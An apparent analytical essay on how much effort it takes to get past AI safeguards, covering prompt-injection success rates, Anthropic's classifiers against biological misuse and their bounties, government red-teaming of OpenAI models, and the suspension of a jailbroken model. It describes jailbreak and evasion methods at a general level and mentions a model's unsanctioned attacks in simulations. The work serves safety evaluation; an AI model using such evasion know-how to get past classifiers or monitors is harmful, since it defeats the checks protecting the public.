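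Cases that differ in difficulty have the opposite effect, because attackers soon break the easy ones and only the hard ones remain. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one try, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. The formula would have predicted 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within a hundred. A developer can't safely estimate the risk from a hundred tries using the result of one, and has to test with roughly as many tries as real attackers will make.

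Bengio and colleagues report that attackers have an even chance of success after ten tries, based on AI developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates fell somewhat over that period. The data come from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Roughly one attempt in 30 succeeded, but on a selected subset, ten queries were enough to make most models break nearly every rule under test. The number of tries an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on their quality.

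### From prototypes to deployed systems

The twelve failures do not show that safeguards on commercial models fail 90 percent of the time, because most of the twelve defences were research prototypes or small filters. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product, but Nasr and colleagues did not test safeguards such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs against biological misuse. Only two of the twelve defences concern jailbreaks, which matter most for a safety case about misuse.

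The attackers also had advantages that outsiders lack. Some of the automated ones could see a filter's confidence score for each attack. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON both with and without a description of how it works. Attacks succeeded 95 percent of the time with the description and still succeeded 76 percent of the time without it. The people in the competition, however, didn't know which defences they faced, if any.

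Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen cases. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a wider family of defences in which ordinary software outside the model enforces the rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups, including one defence of this kind. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets, while a check in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check helps protect a known password, but it is less useful against misuse because nobody can list in advance all the wordings of a dangerous answer.

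Commercial models have improved a great deal since the twelve-defence study. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. In another, 2.0 percent succeeded within 15 tries, down from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discusses a system that withstood 6,000 attempts. If future attempts resemble those, each probably has less than a 0.05 percent chance of success. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

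*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that warning. By autumn 2026, human-devised attacks from Gray Swan's competition worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then set teams of AI agents to attack several models, including four versions of Gemini, and some attacks succeeded against even the most robust. Every model was less robust against more capable attackers. The test was easier for attackers than real use would be, because the agents only had to trigger harmless actions and Google's protections outside the model were switched off. Even so, a developer who relied only on the human competition would have thought the problem nearly solved.

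Account bans limit how many tries an attacker gets. With a 1 percent chance of success per try, an attacker banned after ten tries has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding before the ban, and would need nine accounts to reach about 60 percent. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) finds that limits on tries protect robust models much better than weak ones, and one small model it tested failed in every case within ten tries. Bans do less against prompt injection, since a person who plants text on a web page may have no account to ban.

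Attackers can also practise on a model where nobody will ban them. When Jain and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from their contests, the attacks worked in 67 percent of trials on the model they had first beaten and in 12 percent on the other two. The second rate varied widely between models. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The protection a developer gets from bans therefore depends partly on how closely its model resembles one that attackers can use freely.

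## Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse

The study of twelve defences left out the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its most capable models to keep people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of these classifiers and has published many of the results, so readers can follow one defence through almost two years of attacks.

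### How the classifiers work

An input classifier screens what a user sends to the model, and an output classifier screens the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. A student can get a full explanation of how soap forms, but a request for how to purify a nerve agent gets no answer or one that breaks off mid-sentence.

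Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic has trained for this one job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training then writes sample requests and answers for each kind, and other programs translate the samples, reword them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger comes up, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new samples.

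Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using a sample of prompts from their first red-team exercise. These attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2 percent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers.

### Two exercises in early 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to the first exercise, and 183 of them were active over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they usually quote a more cautious "over 3,000".

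None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best tester answered six questions across all of that tester's reports.

Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic counts only universal jailbreaks as successes because it expects a weapons project to need many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed detailed answers at ten independent steps, the attacker's chance of getting them all would be 0.6^10, or 0.6 percent. But real attackers can seek the missing answers from another model or a textbook,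 so Willison's objection has some merit.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was much stricter than anything the company could have released. Clymer and colleagues require that the tested safeguards be no stronger than the real ones, so by that standard this result would not have counted as direct evidence for a deployed system.

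From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to attack another version, which blocked questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same name as the paper, gives the results. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, nobody finished all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal, and the other two used methods that were not universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

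On 3 February, Anthropic had good evidence that 183 motivated people had failed to find a universal jailbreak for its prototype. A week later, the public had found one for a related system with a similar amount of effort. Anthropic points out that the public challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the classifiers stayed the same all week. But few participants could have had much practice against such classifiers, because most language models did not yet use them.

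### The argument of May 2025

Anthropic's rules call for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on any model that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the classifiers and the measures around them meet this standard. The report sets no numerical limit on risk, unlike Clymer and colleagues' example. Instead, Anthropic commits to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

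The argument starts from the attacker's needs. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a jailbreak that works on most questions and keeps working. The classifiers make such jailbreaks hard to find. If someone finds one anyway, Anthropic has three ways to learn of it:

- Offline monitoring uses slower and stronger classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks.
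- A bug bounty paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting one.
- Threat intelligence firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

Anthropic then fixes the vulnerability through rapid response, often within one to ten days, or within weeks or months if it needs a new kind of defence. An attacker would therefore rarely have a working jailbreak for long enough to finish a project.

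Anthropic wrote that because attackers and defenders both adapt, "the overall effectiveness of our safeguards may shift dynamically". It listed the testers' inexperience with classifiers among the limits of its evidence and said that the future balance between attackers and defenders "remains to be seen". But it expected its system to become more robust over time, because training against one kind of jailbreak had helped against others. This result came from a fixed collection of generated attacks, so it is weak evidence about people who respond to each fix.

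The red-team results also came from earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic was about to release, so Anthropic replayed successful attacks from its outside testing. The release candidate blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. This is good evidence that the new classifiers handled old attacks at least as well as that system did, but little evidence of how they would have done against the same testers with two months to attack them.

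Anthropic promised to review the whole argument at least once a year, and to investigate and correct any important change within 30 days of learning of it. By February 2026, parts of the argument had weakened. Fixes were slow, and in its risk report that month Anthropic said it had also de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. Detection then depended more on the bounty and the threat intelligence firms, and therefore on people choosing to report a jailbreak or to advertise it where someone was looking.

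### Retraining on new jailbreaks

The main technique of rapid response is to retrain a classifier on a jailbreak soon after discovering it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six known jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, the researchers gave the defence one successful example, and a language model made 1,000 attempts to write variations on it. They then trained an input classifier on the variations and on harmless prompts.

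Averaged over three models, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks that used the same strategies and by a factor of more than 15 for variants that the classifier had not seen. Adding the generated variations to the original training examples lowered the success rate across both kinds of attack from about 12 percent to about 1.3 percent.

Suppose a variant succeeds 30 percent of the time before retraining (an invented figure) and 2 percent afterwards. If tries are independent, the number an attacker needs for an even chance of success rises from two to about 35. This would discourage a person who types each prompt by hand and risks a ban, but it would hardly slow down a program with many accounts.

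Anthropic ran a more realistic test for its ASL-3 report. It took about 16,000 prompts from the first red-team exercise, divided them by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deployment could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

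Neither test included attackers who reacted to the retraining. Peng and colleagues fixed their variants in advance. In Anthropic's test, the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and never saw the new one. The split by date captures how people's methods drifted over the exercise, but not how they would have responded if a favourite method had stopped working. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the technique might design attacks to exploit it, and leave this to further research.

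A proper test would keep paying the same people to attack the retrained classifier. Anthropic does something similar when it significantly changes its classifiers, running a dedicated bounty before it deploys the new system.

### The version of January 2026

Further testing of the early classifiers found two families of attack that exploited the same weakness. Separate input and output classifiers checked the prompt and the answer, so an answer could pass if it looked harmful only alongside the prompt. Anthropic's newer "exchange" classifiers check the two together. To save computing power, the January version first runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and sends only about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier.

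Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on this version without finding a universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the same result, give the time as 1,736 hours, and compare the result with three earlier systems. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and universal if it gets the model to answer all eight at that level.

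| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The paper therefore confirms the headline, but the comparison makes it less impressive. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and there would be about a 32 percent chance of finding none. So the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the January version was any better. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is more informative. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 of them, and the chance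 of finding one or none would be about 12 percent. (Both calculations treat attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they were not.)

The test conditions also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made testers more effective, which would make the improvement larger than it looks. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for less universal attacks, so testers may have reported fewer of those attacks.

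According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not predict what better-equipped attackers could do, even though it came from almost three times as many attempts as the January version received.

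The hours are also hard to interpret. Testers of the January version made about 114 attempts an hour, almost two a minute, so some probably used scripts. Anthropic says its bounty has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. If each spent ten hours a month, they would match the 1,736 hours in under two months.

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The January bounty result still held for the people and methods in the bounty, but within weeks it was a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly finds that defenders had made progress by January and that newer attacks then made jailbreaks easier to find. It adds that defenders often have to block harmless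 requests to keep up, as Anthropic knowingly did with the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

In the same month, Anthropic promised in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to keep its protections at least as rigorous, but said it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### What it costs to get past the classifiers

The classifiers have made evasion take much more effort. Before them, according to Anthropic, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks. In the 2025 public challenge, each of the four people who answered all eight questions needed at least 33 hours, and their average was 50. These were the most successful participants. All participants together spent 3,700 hours, or 925 per success, which is closer to what an ordinary participant should have expected to need.

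People who found a successful method still had to work on the remaining questions. Those who had already answered seven of the eight needed at least three more hours for the last one.

Jailbreaking can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the attacks that had beaten the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. In a trial for the ASL-3 report, 24 people without biology training had two or three days to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Those who used a protected model through an expert's jailbreak did about as well as those with only an internet search, while those with an unprotected model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against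 assuming that all jailbreaks degrade answers this much.

Successful evasions became rarer, but the time each one took did not clearly rise from one version to the next. Finding a universal jailbreak took an average of 27 hours for the oldest system in the table and 100 hours for the exchange classifier, but the second figure comes from a single case. The one high-risk vulnerability in the January version took 30 hours, slightly less than the average of 33 for the two-stage system. Anthropic had raised its top bounty to $45,000 by February 2026, which fits with jailbreaks becoming scarcer, although a company may also raise a bounty to attract more testers.

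Someone who goes around the classifiers avoids these difficulties. In the first exercise, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let text through after the output classifier had flagged it. The Next Web reports that in 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview running without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low, because it had not considered its contractor platforms.

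Automation may make it easier to attack the classifiers directly. Anthropic had aimed to build a red-teaming system that outperformed the hundreds of people in its bounty, because it might one day face more sophisticated attackers. In October 2026 it reported that it had succeeded. The company compared the system with human entries to bounties that ran between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of its biological classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

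The comparison takes the best entry for each question separately, so it does not show that any single jailbreak got answers to all eight. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's system, and they know less about the classifiers than the company does. But anyone who builds a comparable tool could attack for days with little human work, and a 2025 measurement that evasion takes 50 skilled hours would no longer describe the work that attacker has to do.

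## Government tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic ran or paid for most of the published attacks on its classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of several developers, and one of its results is the strongest evidence that safeguards are becoming harder to defeat. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse as past those of a model released six months earlier.

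### The 40-fold rise

An expert searched for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer requests for help with biological misuse. The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the older model, which then complied with 98 percent of the requests. The newer model required a new, complex attack that took more than seven hours, and it then complied with 89 percent. The Institute credits improvements of this kind to better safety training, extra monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

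If the 100 people from the earlier example, who together spend 1,000 hours a month attacking a model, were all as skilled as the Institute's experts, they would find 6,000 jailbreaks a month at ten minutes each and about 143 at seven hours each. Cancelling the improvement would take roughly 40 times as many attackers, or 40 times the hours. Most attackers are much less skilled, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

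However, the ten minutes cover only the time needed to use an attack that someone else had discovered, while the seven hours include the discovery. If somebody had published the second attack before the developer fixed it, other people might also have needed only minutes to use it.

Each figure also comes from a single search, and how long a search takes depends heavily on luck. If jailbreaks turned up at random, at a steady average rate for each model, an observed ratio of 42 between the two search times would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.1 and 1,600 (a 95 percent confidence interval). This range is probably too wide, because the Institute's experts also know that an easy public attack worked on one model and that they had to invent a new attack for the other. I trust the direction of the change much more than the number 40.

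The Institute does not name either model in the 40-fold comparison, so they may come from different companies. If they do, part of the rise would reflect the change of company. In another of the Institute's comparisons, the latest models from two companies took about 30 minutes and about five hours.

By the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute still considers strong safeguards valuable because they delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. For this purpose, safeguards only have to hold long enough for governments and others to prepare.

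### GPT-5.5

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for help with such misuse. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checked the answers in them and blocked the most dangerous ones.

The Institute's experts got past all of these safeguards with six hours of work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and safeguards. Their universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

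OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a separate six-hour jailbreak for each of 100 exchanges would spend 600 hours on evasion, but a universal jailbreak that took six hours would work for all of them.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the Institute to check had a configuration fault, so the Institute couldn't verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside red-team campaigns. This offers some reassurance about those attacks, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the final set-up blocks the attack that had worked on everything.

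### GPT-5.6

Three months later, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, whose largest model is Sol. For Sol and the mid-sized Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests a harmful answer, the text pauses while a separate check determines whether to block it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

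This doesn't mean that the safeguards are ten times as hard to get past. A developer can block more by refusing a wider range of requests, which also stops more legitimate security work, and OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a weaker model. The amount blocked is also a poor measure of what an attacker can do after finding a way through. OpenAI found that without the surrounding safeguards, Sol resisted multi-step jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, so any gain in robustness came mainly from those safeguards. The safeguards were weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On deliberately difficult test cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biological ones and 80.6 percent of the cyber ones.

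OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. (It counts in hours of an Nvidia A100 chip or the equivalent, so a single chip would have needed about 80 years.) It tested the best attack from these searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Set-up | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
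| Jailbreak, with the safeguards as they were at first | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards after repairs | 0% |

Some jailbreaks make a model much less capable, as two attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers did. The first two rows show that this one barely reduced the model's capability, so protection against it had to come entirely from the safeguards.

The Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system. Press and online accounts say it found universal jailbreaks every time, which is correct for cybersecurity. OpenAI writes that the Institute found them in every round up to the launch, often within hours, and that the attacks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Some of the attacks worked for long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI had worked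 to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch, but the Institute "expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks".

This is OpenAI's account, not the Institute's, but a company has little reason to exaggerate such a result. Either the 700,000 GPU hours of automated search had missed attacks that a few experts could find in hours, or it had found them and OpenAI had not yet managed to block them. A safety case that cited only the computing time would have given a misleading impression of how thoroughly anyone had searched.

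### Why the hours do not form a trend

It is tempting to put these times in order of date and look for a slope.

| Target | Kind of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model in the 40-fold comparison | Biological | 10 minutes | Expert used a public attack |
| Newer model in the 40-fold comparison | Biological | Over 7 hours | Expert developed a new attack |
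| One model that Davies describes | Biological | About 5 hours | Developer had put special effort into this area |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | Less well defended |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI supplied the requests |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | Several rounds, with inside information |

The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six hours in April 2026 does not establish that defenders have stopped improving, because the first figure is for biology and the second is for cybersecurity. Treating the rise from ten minutes for "other harms" to six hours as a 36-fold improvement assumes that the other harms Davies had in mind were about as well defended as cybersecurity was at the time.

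Davies's two figures differ by a factor of 30, even though the same team attacked the same model. The choice of topic can therefore change the result almost as much as the six months of progress did in the 40-fold comparison. Companies often build monitors for only one kind of misuse, and topics with few harmless uses are easier to block. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a company's security staff and an attacker may both want to know where its software is weak.

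The testers also change. Davies's team had been attacking models for two years by the time of his talk, and OpenAI says its private red-teamers also build up their techniques from one launch to the next. If a team becomes twice as productive and still needs six hours, the safeguards have become about twice as hard to break. Better tools have a similar effect. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. Six hours of expert work with such a tool may include far more attempts than six hours of writing prompts by hand.

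For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the Institute read the reasoning of the model that judges answers, gave it the exact wording of the rules, and immediately showed it how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company had also provided versions of the model without some of the guardrails and switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. A criminal with an ordinary account has none of this access and may lose the account partway through an attack. This access and the freedom to adapt each attack help explain why the Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, while FAR.AI's fixed pool of known techniques produced none for Sol.

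Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Time is still more useful than a success rate on a fixed list of prompts, because it is closer to what a safety case needs to measure, which is how much effort evasion takes. But to establish a trend, testers would need to use the same requests and have the same access each time, run several searches per model, and keep some record of how much better they had become.

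### Repairing one attack or removing its kind

OpenAI reduced the success rate of its best automated attack from 10 percent to zero, which showed that it had blocked that attack. The Institute expected similar jailbreaks, a concern that applies to the whole family of attacks to which a reported one belongs. If the attacks in a family exploit the same defect, blocking one of them delays an attacker only a little.

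Patching individual attacks is still worthwhile because it makes published jailbreaks useless and forces each attacker to start searching again. As with Anthropic's retrained classifiers, finding out whether the next search takes longer requires having the same people attack the patched system and timing them.

Suppose a team has been finding a new universal jailbreak every six hours on average, at random intervals. If a repair made no difference to the rest of the family, the chance that the team would then search for t hours without success would be

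e^(−t/6)

For 18 hours this is about 5 percent. If a team searches for three times its average search time and finds nothing, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the repair removed more than the reported attack. If the team finds another attack in five hours, the developer has probably repaired only one of many. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the Institute succeeded in every round but does not say how long each round took. The times might have risen from round to round, which would be good news, but outsiders cannot tell.

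A second kind of evidence comes from attackers whose methods the developer did not use in building the defence. If a model resists their attacks about as well as those it was trained on, the developer has probably fixed a general weakness.

### GPT-6 and later models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its tests of the model include some evidence of both kinds. Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find would therefore give an attacker more than it did with GPT-5.6.

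The headline result of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe biological category, the figures were 98.2 percent and 10.3 percent. These comparisons overstate Astra's advantage because OpenAI had its attacking models write the prompts specifically to break earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that change their approach during a conversation, which OpenAI had kept out of training too. The result against these adaptive attackers is the better evidence that the improvement extends beyond known attacks, though it covers only the model itself and all the attackers were OpenAI's own.

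OpenAI then tested Astra together with its safeguards (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks, so the safeguards seem to stop similar attacks too. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added defences against them and was still testing those defences when it published the card.

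Four private red-team organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the rules while leaving the model capable. The four that tested GPT-5.6 had reported attacks that OpenAI needed to fix before launch. This looks like real progress, since OpenAI describes long-standing relationships with its testers and again gave them feedback from inside the safeguards. But OpenAI changed how it graded attacks, so some findings that counted in July might not have counted in September.

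The computing times don't show which model faced more attack pressure either. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of its automated search on Astra, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. But the Astra figure leaves out the attacking models' computing time, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient, so fewer hours could mean more attack pressure.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, checked whether the safeguards refuse the right biological requests. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also refused 4.7 percent of harmless ones, up from 1 percent. These rates measure which requests OpenAI has chosen to block, not how long an attacker would need to get around the safeguards.

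On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both resist OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 percent of the cyber prompts and Luna refused 87.5 percent, although OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general. OpenAI kept the safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6 around both models. Their resistance to the Institute's kind of attack depends on how much the better training adds to those safeguards and on how well the July repairs still work.

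OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra mentions no testing by AISI. The only post on Astra in AISI's list up to late October 2026 is about unsanctioned attacks that the model carried out in simulations, not attempts to jailbreak it. The July result for GPT-5.6 therefore appears to be the latest public government finding on how well an OpenAI model resists jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added entries for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber, bringing the number of newer models to at least five.

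## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although AISI had found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. A few weeks earlier, a much narrower jailbreak had led the US government to issue an order that kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

### Four days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that pass suspicious requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

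On 12 June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past Fable 5's filters in under 48 hours. A different jailbreak caused the withdrawal. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

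Accounts of the next morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

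### What the release assumed about attackers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes several attempts to break the cyber safeguards before the release.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours; some multi-step attacks after two more days |
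| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five trying another | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

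AISI had not yet got the model to carry out long attacks reliably from start to finish, but it was still improving its method when Anthropic released Fable 5. It warned that its times did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period. The bounty participants had no direct programming access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, which Anthropic's automated red-teamer could do.

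Anthropic did not assume that attackers would weaken. It expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. But a model stays on sale for months, so a defence that lasts for days is useful only if the developer can keep repairing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert needs 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that 20 experts outside the company each search for ten hours a week. Together they find an average of four a week. If Anthropic blocks each one two days after its discovery, and discoveries come at random, at least one will be working 68 percent of the time (1 − e^(−8/7)). That share rises to 90 percent with 40 experts, and falls to 25 percent with 20 experts and repairs after 12 hours. These figures are too high if one repair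 often blocks several jailbreaks.

The release decision therefore relied on an estimate of how many capable people would attack Fable 5 and how soon Anthropic would learn of successful attacks, neither of which the tests measured. To help detect attacks, Anthropic had started keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it said carried "real costs" with customers.

### The dispute over severity

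On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that recalling models over findings like this would halt almost all new releases in the industry.

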